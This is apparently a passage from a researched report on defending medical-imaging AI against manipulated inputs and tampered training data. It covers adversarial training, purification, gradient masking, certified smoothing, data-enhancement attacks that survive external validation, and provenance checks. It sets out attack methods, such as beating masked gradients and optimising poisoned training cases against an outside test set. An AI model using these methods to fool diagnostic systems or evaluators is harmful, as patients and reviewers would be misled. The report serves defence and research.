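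Some false alarms will still be useful. Lee and colleagues designed their score to detect any image unlike the training data, including unmanipulated ones. A flagged scan might show a rare disease or come from a new type of scanner, and either way the model's answer deserves less trust.

A cluster of flags is more informative than a single flag. With a 1% false-positive rate, a clinic that sends 200 unaltered images should get about two flags. If it gets 15, chance is very unlikely to be the cause, and the hospital should find out whether the clinic has a new camera or somebody has been altering its images.

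## Can a diagnostic model be made to withstand manipulated images?

Developers can try to make the diagnostic model itself give the right answer on an altered image, whereas adding a detector leaves the model as easy to fool as before. They can train the model on attacked images, clean each image before it reaches the model, or average the model's answers over many noisy copies of the image. Averaging can give a mathematical guarantee, but only against very small changes. All these methods tend to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

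### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst version of each image within the perturbation budget. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* writes this as

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

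The attacker's maximisation now sits inside the developer's minimisation. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of training images with their correct diagnoses.
2. It holds the model's parameters still and runs a few steps of PGD on each image.
3. It holds the altered images still and computes how the loss on them, judged by the correct diagnoses, depends on each parameter.
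4. It moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. It draws the next batch and attacks again from scratch, because changes that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

The earlier linear model, whose 50,176 weights were all 0.01 or −0.01, shows what this does. It gave a sick patient a probability of disease of 0.80, which an attack of 1/255 per pixel cut to 0.36. Suppose it gives a healthy person 0.20, which the same attack raises to 0.64. Now take one pixel with a positive weight and the same brightness, 0.5, in both people. The attacker darkens it to 0.496 in the sick patient and brightens it to 0.504 in the healthy one. Training on the pair changes the pixel's weight by the step size times

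0.64 × (0.496 − 0.504) ≈ −0.005

so the weight shrinks. Ordinary training on this pair would leave it alone. The weight would grow only if the pixel were brighter in the sick patient by more than 2/255, which is more than the attacker can fake. Over many rounds, the model stops relying on differences that an attacker could create or erase.

Some of those faint differences are useful, which is why accuracy on ordinary images falls. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment by Ilyas's team, using medical images instead of photographs. Networks that could learn only from the faint differences correctly classified 59.2% of tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing among nine types. On X-rays for pneumonia they reached 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

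Mouton's team then trained networks adversarially with ε = 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. Dhar, Xia and colleagues also used AutoAttack, but with ε = 8/255, in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). The table gives the accuracy of adversarially trained models, with Mouton's results in the 4/255 rows and Dhar's in the 8/255 rows.

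| Images | Attack budget | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | 4/255 | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-ray (pneumonia) | 4/255 | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal OCT | 4/255 | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Abdominal CT (organs) | 4/255 | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 4/255 | 74.8% | 64.8% |
| Chest X-ray (NIH collection) | 8/255 | 89.1% | 74.2% |
| Colorectal tissue | 8/255 | 92.2% | 76.3% |
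| Skin | 8/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% |
| Retina | 8/255 | 78.2% | 58.3% |

Mouton's ordinary networks got almost every attacked image wrong, so the gain is large. But accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2 to 12 percentage points, including from 88.6% to 76.1% for tissue and from 82.9% to 72.6% for OCT. Training also took about ten times as much computing, because the software ran ten attack steps for every step of learning. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and Mouton's team has not checked whether the figures hold for full-size scans.

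When Dhar's team doubled the attack budget to 16/255, accuracy fell by about another ten points on all four of their collections. So a model trained to resist small changes can still fail against larger ones.

Adversarial training led to a smaller loss of accuracy on unaltered images in a large model that answers questions about medical images. In *SafeMed-R1*, that accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.8%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 26.1% to 82.3%. During training, the attack changed the model's internal representation of its input by up to 0.01, which isn't comparable with a limit on pixel changes. The paper doesn't state the attack budget used in the test, so its accuracy under attack can't be compared with the results in the table.

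### Cleaning the image first

Input cleaning leaves the diagnostic model alone and puts another program, ψ, in front of it. The *Survey* describes the aim as choosing ψ to

minimise the average of L(f(ψ(x + δ)), y) + λ × L(f(ψ(x)), y)

where *f* is the diagnostic model. The first term rewards a cleaner that removes attacks, the second penalises one that spoils unaltered images, and λ sets the balance between them.

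JPEG compression and blurring need no training. They remove fine detail, where much of an attack's noise usually sits. They helped the chest X-ray model in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* little against the diffusion attack and only slightly more against PGD. Blurring raised its AUC from 0.496 to 0.512, and compression raised it to 0.533. A denoiser is a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones.

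Diffusion-based purification first adds *more* noise, enough to drown the attacker's pattern, and then uses an image generator to remove all of it. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, used a generator that somebody else had already trained. Such a generator works in stages, each with its own mixture of picture and noise, so they had to find the stage that matched the noise they had added. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the right stage is the one where

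σ² = (1 − α) / α

and α is the share of the picture in the mixture. For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8. The software scales the noisy scan by √0.8 and has the generator predict the clean image in a single step. Predicting it in many small steps worked less well.

Any method that cleans an attack out of an image may also remove signs of disease. The *Survey* points out that the part of a medical image that decides the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels. For example, a nodule 4 pixels wide and 4 high might be 10 grey levels brighter than the lung around it. If a blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 9 by 9 square around it, the nodule will be only 10 × 16/81, or about 2 grey levels, brighter. The blur weakens an attack that randomly brightens or darkens each pixel by one level even more, to about 0.1 levels. But an attacker who knows about the blur can brighten or darken whole blocks of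 pixels together, and a block wider than 9 pixels keeps its full strength in the middle.

A generator could replace an unusual spot with plausible healthy tissue, which would be worse than blurring it. Laousy and colleagues noticed that the edges of skin lesions could lose sharpness and suggested that denoising had removed fine details, but they did not test for missed disease. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) adds that cleaning gives no protection when it fails to remove the attack.

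### Defences that only hid the gradient

A defence can also stop an attack by leaving the attacker with no useful gradient, even though the model is no more stable than before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A developer can make the linear model appear robust by multiplying its log-odds by 1,000. No diagnosis changes, because positive scores stay positive and negative ones stay negative. The sick patient's log-odds rise from 1.39 to about 1,386, and the computer rounds the probability of disease to exactly 1. The input gradient, (p − y) × wᵢ, is then zero for every pixel. The fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged, PGD makes no progress, and the model appears to withstand both attacks perfectly. But an attacker who computes the change from the raw scores drives the log-odds down to about −580, and the patient gets the same wrong diagnosis as before the scaling.

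Other defences masked the gradient less obviously. Rounding pixel values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can leave the rounding out of the gradient calculation and put it back to test the result. Random noise inside a network makes each gradient unreliable, but Dhar and colleagues note that attackers have often beaten such defences by averaging over the noise. If the noise in a gradient is ten times as large as the signal, averaging over 10,000 runs reduces the noise to a tenth of the signal.

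Developers misjudged their models' robustness because they tested them with the same attack that the defence had disabled. An attacker can avoid this obstacle by taking gradients from a substitute model. If that works better than a white-box attack, which uses the target's own gradients, those gradients are probably misleading.

Adversarial training has held up much better in this respect. Dhar's adversarially trained chest X-ray model scored 74.7% against a strong gradient attack and 74.2% against AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free method. The evidence for *SafeMed-R1* is weaker because its developers tested it only against PGD and acknowledge that they did not try attacks designed to defeat its defence.

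### A guarantee from random noise

Even a careful test shows only that a model withstood the attacks researchers tried. Randomised smoothing can prove that no attack below a certain size will change the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the first tight guarantee of this kind, meaning that nobody can prove a larger limit from the same information.

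The software makes thousands of copies of a scan, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and has the model classify them all. The most common answer becomes the diagnosis. Let pA be the share of copies that give this answer and pB the share for the runner-up. Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, in *PromptSmooth*, state the guarantee as follows: the diagnosis cannot change if the straight-line length of the attacker's alteration is less than

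R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For 0.9 it is 1.28 and for 0.1 it is −1.28. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

The proof works because noisy copies of an altered scan look much like noisy copies of the original, as long as the alteration is small compared with the noise, so no model can treat the two sets very differently. In this example, an alteration of length 0.2 could cut the winning answer's share from 90% to about 68% at worst. At a length of 0.32, the worst case is 50%, and the diagnosis might change.

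The attack that defeated the medical models in Ma's experiments is longer than that. Changing all 50,176 pixels of a greyscale image by 1/255 gives a length of

√50,176 / 255 = 224 / 255 ≈ 0.88

so the guarantee does not cover it. The model might still give the right answer, but nothing in the proof rules out that its share falls to about 1%. A radius of 0.32 covers a change of one grey level to about 6,700 pixels, or of 81 levels to a single pixel.

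Running more copies does not easily close the gap. Hussein and colleagues used 10,000 copies and accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk of error in estimating pA. Even if all 10,000 copies gave the same result, the researchers could conclude only that pA was at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80 at σ = 0.25. More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the scan, and at σ = 1 the noise is as large as the difference between black and white.

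The proof also says nothing about whether the diagnosis is right. It guarantees a wrong answer as firmly as a correct one.

### Certified results on medical images

Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of images that the model both classifies correctly and can certify up to a given radius. Dhar and colleagues compared ordinary smoothing with their own network, which also adds noise inside its layers. They also limited the network's scores to changing by at most 2 units for each unit of change in the image. If the top two scores are Δ apart, an attack must change the image by at least Δ/4 to make them equal. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5.

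| Images | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Ordinary smoothing | 89.3% | 52.1% | 12.2% |
| Skin | Dhar's network | 93.1% | 60.4% | 36.6% |
| Chest X-ray | Ordinary smoothing | 73.3% | 39.9% | 21.8% |
| Chest X-ray | Dhar's network | 76.2% | 58.6% | 40.9% |

These figures don't fit well with the rest of the paper. Dhar's skin network is 93.1% accurate on unaltered images here but 74.6% accurate in the team's AutoAttack tests, while the chest network is 76.2% accurate here but 89.5% accurate in those tests. Comparing methods within the table is safer than comparing these figures with the earlier results.

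Hussein's team worked with models that match images to written descriptions. They adjusted the description, without retraining the model, so that the model handled noise better. On tissue images, using 16 labelled examples of each type, they certified 78.2% of images at a radius of 0.1, 52.2% at 0.5 and 17.6% at 1.5. The last figure is not far above the 11% expected from guessing, and it is the most relevant to a one-level attack, because a colour image has three values per pixel, which raises the length of the attack to about 1.52.

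Their full method did much better, with 74.8% at 0.5 and 45.6% at 1.5, but it readjusts the description for every image. The formula assumes that the same classifier reads the original and the altered scan. Altering a scan could change the description, and therefore the classifier, so these higher figures are hard to accept as guarantees.

A model can also be highly stable and still be useless. For example, a model that called every X-ray healthy would have an unlimited radius. On COVID X-rays, the full method certified 52.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, almost as many as the 53.0% it got right without any attack. But there were only two categories, so random guessing would get about 50% right.

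For segmentation, Laousy and colleagues combined smoothing with diffusion denoising and certified each pixel's label separately. The table gives Dice scores for their best network on chest X-rays. The certified scores leave out pixels that the model did not label because its predictions were too uncertain.

| Structure | Ordinary model, no attack | Radius 0.17 | Radius 0.34 | Radius 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
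| Lungs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Collarbones | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The model can still find the lungs and heart under the noise because they are large, but at the largest radius it mostly loses the collarbones, which are thin. A small tumour is more like a collarbone than a lung in this respect, so the model may lose it too. Even this radius is modest, since changing every pixel of a 512 by 512 X-ray by one grey level produces a perturbation with a length of about 2.

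Smoothing is also slow. Hussein's team measured 4 minutes 40 seconds per image for an earlier method based on diffusion, so a hospital's 100,000 scans a year would take one processor about 324 days. Their own method took 1.9 seconds per image. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, calculate that smoothing can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies with little loss. That would help large models most. *SafeMed-R1* includes smoothing in its design but reports no certified results, and its developers describe the amount of computing required as an open problem.

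A certificate for the diagnosis doesn't cover the model's confidence. An attacker could leave "benign" in place and raise its probability from 55% to 99%, and a doctor might then cancel a biopsy. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) grouped predictions by confidence and estimated, for each group, a limit on how far an attack of length 0.1 could push confidence away from actual accuracy. On eight kinds of medical image, the limits held for 90% to 99% of groups. They aren't guaranteed to hold because the method estimates the model's sensitivity from the gradient at a single point. The limits were also loose. For the two smaller transformers tested, they differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

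### Is the protection worth the lost accuracy?

Every patient bears the cost of a robust model, while only the victims of an attack benefit. Raff's team had compared the two by assuming that attacks have no effect on the robust model. The new results allow a more realistic comparison. If robust training costs *C* points of accuracy on unaltered images and gains *G* points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked images is above

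C / (C + G)

The last column of the table assumes that an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as any other.

| Model | C | G | Break-even share | If attacks do ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue (Mouton's team) | 12.5 | 57.5 | 18% | 2.1% |
| Retinal OCT (Mouton's team) | 10.3 | 59.0 | 15% | 1.7% |
| Image-text model (*SafeMed-R1*) | 2.7 | 56.2 | 4.5% | 0.5% |

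At a hospital with 100,000 scans a year, even the smallest of these losses in accuracy would add about 2,700 wrong answers without any attack. The defence would be justified only if attackers altered about 4,500 scans a year, and there is no public record of even one. A missed cancer harms the patient just as much whether a defence or an attack caused it. The hospital can also protect the files themselves, which doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

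Robust training is easier to justify where somebody has a reason to cheat. If an insurer pays for surgery based on a model's output, as in Finlayson's example, the share of altered images could well exceed 4.5%. Deliberate harm to a chosen patient, through a weakness the hospital knew about, is also morally different from a random mistake. Wasserman argues that developers should give the two kinds of accuracy nearly equal priority, because people will have to hand some diagnostic work over to AI entirely if it is to make good care more accessible.

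On present evidence the sceptics have the better argument for a hospital where radiologists read every scan. The insurer's model is a closer call.

Ordinary image faults can also reduce a model's accuracy, even when no attacker is involved. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue that worst-case attacks represent clinical practice poorly, and that developers should measure how often a model stays right under random, realistic changes. Their ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of clean tissue images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 66.0% when the images were out of focus and 40.2% when they had motion blur.

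Adversarial training may also help with blur, noise, compression and altered contrast. When Mouton's team tested their models on images with these faults, the adversarially trained model scored 45.8% on tissue, against 24.9% for the ordinary one, and 60.9% on OCT, against 27.7%. If about a quarter of a clinic's OCT images were this poor, the adversarially trained model would make fewer mistakes overall, even without an attack. Adversarial training did not help on the pneumonia X-rays. The team also did not try training the ordinary models on blurred or noisy images, which takes much less computation and might close the gap.

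Several methods aim to reduce the loss of accuracy. Mouton's team already used one of them, a training loss called TRADES, which adds two parts:

loss on the unaltered image + β × (difference between the model's answers on the unaltered and attacked images)

A smaller β favours accuracy on unaltered images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists other ways to do this, such as giving more weight to the images that the model gets wrong, or adding unlabelled images to the training data. The simplest way is to mix in more unaltered images, though this still trades away some accuracy under attack. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), which used ordinary photographs, giving unaltered images more weight raised the larger network's accuracy on them from 94.2% to 94.6%, but lowered its accuracy under attack at 8/255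 from 48.3% to 46.6%.

Changing the network's design has given mixed results. Wasserman added a component that concentrates on the most informative parts of the image. With it, a ResNet-50 for skin images still did better than chance at ε = 0.01, where the plain version got everything wrong. The modified version lost only 2.5 points on unaltered images. But the same component made a different network, for chest X-rays, easier to fool. The small five-layer network that Rodriguez's team tested resisted attacks far better than a ResNet-50 and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy may therefore be milder for simple diagnostic tasks than Mouton's figures suggest.

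An average loss can also hide large differences. In *SafeMed-R1*, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the model that answers directly by 4.8 points on OCT scans and 3.1 on MRI, but raised it by 1.6 points on retinal photographs and 0.6 on X-rays. The collarbone results suggest that patients whose disease appears only as a small detail could lose the most. None of the figures above is broken down by age, sex, skin colour or stage of disease. An average loss of 2.9 points could mean a loss of 1 point for 90% of patients and 20 points for the other 10%, who might be those with early tumours.

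## Would outside testing or data records expose an enhanced dataset?

Sharing data and code does not expose an enhanced dataset, because the planted signal is in the data itself. Other researchers who rerun the analysis get the same false accuracy, and would probably get it with new code too, since the enhancement transferred between types of classifier.

Rerunning an analysis is better at catching honest mistakes. In their study of data leakage, Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a high-profile preprint on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, in which scans from the same patient were in both the training and test data. Someone outside the team noticed the error, and the team quickly corrected it.

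When they wrote their review, Wu and colleagues knew of no practical solution to enhancement attacks. They thought a model's failure on new participants may hint at an attack, but only the raw data and the processing code can confirm it.

### Testing the model on someone else's data

External validation means testing a model on data from a source not used in its training. It should expose an ordinary enhancement, but the first version of the Yale preprint describes an attack designed to survive it.

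Rosenblatt and colleagues altered at most 50 cases in a dataset from the Human Connectome Project and trained a classifier on it. They then tested the classifier on unaltered data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study. Accuracy on this outside dataset rose from about 60% to between 80% and 100%.

The attacker cannot add a signal to the outside cases, so the altered training cases have to change what the model learns. This makes the problem an optimisation with two levels. The attacker looks for altered training data X′ that

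minimise L(outside data, θ*(X′)), where θ*(X′) is the θ that minimises L(X′, θ)

The first part is the attacker's aim, which is for the trained parameters to do well on the outside data. The second part is ordinary training, in which an honest researcher takes the altered data and finds the parameters with the lowest loss. The attacker works out how a small change to one training case would shift those parameters and how that shift would change the loss on the outside data, then alters the case in the direction that lowers the outside loss. A poisoning attacker can use the same two parts to raise the outside loss.

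Accuracy within the altered dataset did not change, so a reader checking for suspiciously good cross-validation results would find none. The attacker would still have to limit the enhancement, because models usually do no better on outside data than on their own, and an external score far above the internal one should raise questions.

The published version of the paper omits this experiment and suggests replication in an independent dataset as a possible defence. The evidence that an attacker can defeat external validation therefore comes from one experiment in an early preprint.

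That preprint also shows a limit of the attack. In another test, the researchers altered up to 100 training cases and varied how many outside cases the model had to get right.

| Outside cases | Best accuracy on them | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.3% | 2 |
| 200 | 96.1% | 8 |
| 400 | 89.6% | 42 |
| 800 | 81.5% | 148 |

A limited number of altered cases had to steer the model towards the right answer for every person in the outside test at once, and each extra person probably made that harder. Even so, a score of 81.5% would look like a success if the score without the alterations was about 60%.

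The attacker also had all these outside cases, with their correct labels, and chose the changes to suit them. A high score on those people is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform on anyone else, even other participants in the same study. But the advantage is realistic. Wu and colleagues note that the field relies on a handful of large shared datasets, so an attacker can often guess which one a reviewer will ask for and get a copy first.

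A hidden test set prevents the attacker from calculating the model's loss on the outside data. A third party, such as a journal or competition organiser, keeps the test cases, runs the model on them and returns only a score. It should also limit the number of attempts, since many scores together could reveal which changes help.

The leakage study recommends a "lockbox", a part of the dataset that researchers leave untouched until the final evaluation. This protects against honest mistakes, but an attacker can alter the whole dataset before setting the lockbox aside.

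Testing on newly recruited patients is an even stronger check, because their data do not yet exist when the attacker alters the training set. The people who recruit these patients also need to process the scans themselves, because the original team could enhance the new data too if it received the scans and diagnoses.

### How to read a disappointing result

A small external test can expose only large exaggerations of a model's performance. Suppose a model's predictions really correlate with people's scores at 0.2. In a test on 200 new people, the measured correlation would usually fall between 0.06 and 0.33 by chance. That would discredit a claimed correlation of 0.6, but the test could easily fail to rule out a claim of 0.3. Researchers would need about 540 people to distinguish a true 0.2 from a claimed 0.3 with reasonable reliability.

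According to Wu and colleagues, many studies that tested brain-based predictions both internally and externally found similar accuracy in the two tests, but most had fewer than 200 people in the external test. Accuracy dropped in two studies that tested about 1,000 people externally.

Those drops can happen without fraud. Hospitals use different scanning and processing methods, and children and older adults often can't lie still for as long as healthy young volunteers. Models can also fail on people who don't fit the majority pattern in the training data, such as older people with unusually good scores on a cognitive test. So when a model does worse elsewhere, its users should stop relying on the original figure, but the drop alone doesn't show why that figure was wrong.

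### Records of where the data came from

Data provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and every change made to it. Rosenblatt's team suggest DataLad, a free program for tracking data, as a possible defence. *TrainTracks*, a system for training models on sensitive medical data, also uses DataLad and describes it as an established tool in neuroscience.

*FAIRly big* (Wagner, Waite and colleagues, 2022) explains that DataLad identifies each file by a cryptographic hash, a short code that depends on the file's entire contents. If someone changes one edge of a connectome by 0.01, the code no longer matches. DataLad saves the code in a history that lists each change with its date, time and author. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the scan, so a hospital could let outsiders check the history without giving them patients' images.

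DataLad can also record how one file was made from another. In *DataLad*, Halchenko, Meyer and colleagues (2021) describe a function that runs a processing command and saves the details so that someone else can rerun exactly the same command later. Wagner's team used such records to process UK Biobank brain scans, and then recomputed individual results on a laptop. Their version of the dataset had 42,715 participants and 43 million files.

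A sceptic could use the same kind of record to check a shared set of connectomes:

1. Obtain the original scans and rerun the recorded processing.
2. Subtract the recomputed connectomes from the shared ones.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict each person's diagnosis from these differences alone, and test it on people left out of its training.

Rounding and different software versions may leave small differences, but those should not predict who has schizophrenia. The differences left by an enhancement attack should predict it very well, because the attacker chose them by diagnosis. No one appears to have tested this prediction on enhanced data. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who recovered nearly all the labels from the noise added to unlearnable photographs.

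If somebody had passed off the enhanced University of California data as genuine, comparing it with the original scans in a public archive would probably have exposed it. A careful attacker would avoid this by choosing data that only their own laboratory had collected.

### Data altered before the record begins

DataLad tracks files only from the time someone first saves them in it. If an attacker has already altered the files, DataLad gives the altered versions valid checksums and a history that shows no tampering. Rosenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

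A smaller weakness is that someone who holds the only copy of the history could replace it with a new one. DataLad builds on Git, a program for tracking changes to software, and Git takes the author's name and the date from the user's own computer. *IntegriLAB* (2025) proposes tracking the provenance of neuroimaging data with a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. A blockchain entry can show that a file existed by a certain date, but a file altered the day before would get an equally permanent entry.

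A hospital could catch more tampering by starting the data record at the scanner. The scanner would calculate a hash as soon as it produced the raw data and send the hash to a server that the researchers can't edit. Any later change to the raw file would then show up, including legitimate ones such as removing the patient's name, so the hospital would need to keep the originals and a record of each later step.

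Another option is to send the raw scans to a third-party laboratory for processing. If the laboratory receives the diagnoses only after finishing the connectomes, its staff cannot carry out an enhancement attack, because they don't know which way to alter each person's data. The laboratory would still need the scanner's hashes to check that nobody had changed the scans on the way.

Someone who could tamper with the scanner's software, or alter the data before the machine calculated the hash, could still evade both measures, but would have to plant a signal strong enough to survive processing.

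Hashing the scans doesn't stop a researcher from changing diagnoses in a spreadsheet or leaving out participants who don't suit the model. The record therefore has to include the original diagnoses and everyone who was scanned, as well as the files in the final dataset.

### How honest mistakes produce the same result

No real enhancement attacks are known, and most inflated results probably have a more ordinary cause, such as data leakage. Reviews cited in the leakage study found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields and possible leakage in 10 of 57 brain-imaging studies.

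Rosenblatt and colleagues introduced leakage on purpose to measure how much it matters. They used four collections of connectomes, the largest with nearly 8,000 people, to predict age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test. They compared correct methods with flawed ones in more than 400 versions of the analysis. The main results come from a collection of 424 to 605 young people, with 100 repetitions of fivefold cross-validation. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values, and how much each mistake changed it.

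| Predicted | Correct analysis | Edges chosen using everyone's data | 20% of participants duplicated | Covariates removed using everyone's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | +0.17 | +0.14 | −0.09 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | +0.47 | +0.28 | −0.06 |

Covariates are other characteristics that researchers adjust for. When the researchers adjusted for them using all the data at once instead of within the training data, the model looked worse than it was. Putting members of the same family in both training and test data made almost no difference here, although it raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.04 in a group made up entirely of twins.

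The first two mistakes inflated results most for traits that are hard to predict from a connectome. Leakage added little to predictions of age, which is easy to predict, but accounted for nearly all of the model's apparent ability to predict attention problems. Choosing edges from everyone's data also changed the model's weights, which correlated with those from the correct analysis at only 0.39 to 0.72 across the four collections. A neuroscientist who used the flawed model to find important brain connections could therefore study the wrong ones.

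The effect of leakage was less predictable in small samples. In one dataset, putting relatives in both the training and test sets changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25 with 100 participants, and by between −0.12 and +0.13 with 400. A single surprising result from a small study could therefore easily be due to chance.

Duplicates can also arise without anyone copying a file. *Identifiability in Functional Connectivity May Unintentionally Inflate Prediction Results* examines what happens when researchers treat several scans of one person as if they came from different people. Among 3,843 scans of 1,529 people, a scan's closest match was another scan of the same person 62.5% of the time. Further processing raised this to 97.3%. If one of a person's scans is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can do well by matching the person's scans.

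### Telling leakage from enhancement

Leakage usually comes from how researchers analyse the data, while an enhancement attack changes the data themselves. Different checks should therefore give different results. The table lists the expected results, but nobody appears to have run all of these checks on an enhanced dataset.

| Check | Edges chosen using everyone's data | Duplicated participants | Enhancement |
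|---|---|---|---|
| Run the published code on the published data | High accuracy | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Keep training and test participants properly separate | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls once each person's scans stay together | Accuracy stays high |
| Run the published code on random data | Code still finds a "signal" | No signal, unless the random data include duplicates | No signal |
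| Look for nearly identical connectomes | Nothing unusual | Suspicious pairs | Nothing unusual |
| Recompute the connectomes from the original scans | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | Connectomes differ in a way that follows the diagnosis |

The leakage study recommends the third check, repeating an analysis on synthetic data, for any surprising result. The check takes little effort and doesn't need access to patients' scans. Code that finds a strong relationship in random numbers is flawed.

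Only the last check separates enhancement from a confound, which is a real difference in the data that has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose a hospital scanned all its patients on one machine and all its healthy volunteers on another. A classifier could appear to diagnose the disease by telling the machines apart. As with an enhanced dataset, the result would hold up under correct cross-validation but vanish at another hospital. But the recomputed connectomes would match the shared ones, because the difference was already in the scans.

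A mismatch would not prove fraud either, because a faulty script might have processed patients and volunteers differently. Investigators would need to find the step that introduced the difference and ask whoever ran it to explain.

### Looking for traces without the originals

A sceptic often has only the shared connectomes to examine. Statistical checks for fraud typically look for signs such as repeated records, odd patterns of digits, or too much or too little variation. An enhancement attack can leave none of these signs. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* found that the alterations did not affect other analyses of the same data, which is direct evidence that some routine checks would miss them.

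The earlier illustration shows why the variation would look normal. Each edge varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the attacker moved it by about 0.011, which raises the standard deviation by about 0.1%. With 245 people, chance alone makes an estimate of the standard deviation uncertain by about 4.5%, so the change is far too small to detect by checking one edge at a time.

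Checking the whole table may work better, because the correlations in a connectome have to be consistent with one another. If region A correlates with B at 0.9, and B with C at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. The published attack adjusts every correlation without enforcing these rules, so it could produce a table that no scan could have generated. When a scan has fewer time points than the brain map has regions, the rules are so tight that almost any arbitrary change would break them.

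This follows from the mathematics of correlations, but no one appears to have published a test of it on enhanced connectomes. The check could give false alarms, for example if researchers had averaged several scans into one table. An attacker who knew about it could adjust each altered table until it satisfied the rules, or alter the time series and then calculate the correlations.

### Retraining as a test

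Retraining the model in a way that disrupts faint signals might also reveal an enhancement. If accuracy collapsed, the model must have relied on a fragile signal. Rosenblatt's team suggest adapting existing defences against adversarial attacks, but expect them to work less well here because an enhancement attacker has much more control.

The Yale team retrained with other classifiers and different penalties on large weights, but this did not expose the enhancement. They did not report trying added noise or adversarial training.

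Adding random noise looks unlikely to remove the enhancement. In the earlier illustration, the attack separated two groups by 16 standard deviations along one direction. If a researcher added noise as large as the natural variation to every edge, the groups would still be about 11 standard deviations apart. Reducing the gap to 2 would take noise about eight times as large as the natural variation, which would also hide any real signal. Research on unlearnable photographs suggests something similar, since Yu's block patterns survived random cropping and flipping.

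Adversarial training is more likely to work. In the illustration, the attacker moved each person's data by 2 units, so training against 2-unit changes in any direction would remove the benefit of the move.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered data, as it did on the tissue images used by Mouton's team. A drop from 99% to 60% on a suspicious set of connectomes would therefore be hard to interpret until someone had measured the usual drop on unaltered ones.

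The Yale team's code is public, so another group could enhance a public dataset, retrain models on both versions with several budgets, and compare how quickly accuracy falls. If accuracy fell much faster on the enhanced version at budgets close to the size of the enhancement, sceptics would have a test that needs neither the original scans nor new patients. The test would be much less useful if accuracy fell just as fast on genuine connectomes.

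## What do regulators require, and what can a hospital check?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a rule in force that expressly requires manufacturers to test diagnostic models against adversarial examples. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mentions such attacks only in draft guidance. The EU's AI Act legally requires protection against them, but this requirement does not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

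The table compares five sets of rules, two of which are FDA guidance documents: *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Manufacturers can depart from guidance if they comply with the law in another way.

| Rule | Status for medical devices | Names manipulated inputs or tampered data? | Minimum robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
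| Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding since March 2023 | No | None |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Altered data and malformed inputs, but not adversarial examples | None |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Yes, both | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding since May 2021 | No | None |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Binding from 2 August 2028 | Yes, both | None |

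### The United States

Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from medical device rules. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that the exemption does not cover software that analyses a medical image or a pattern from a signal acquisition system. A product that diagnosed schizophrenia from connectomes would therefore probably count as a device.

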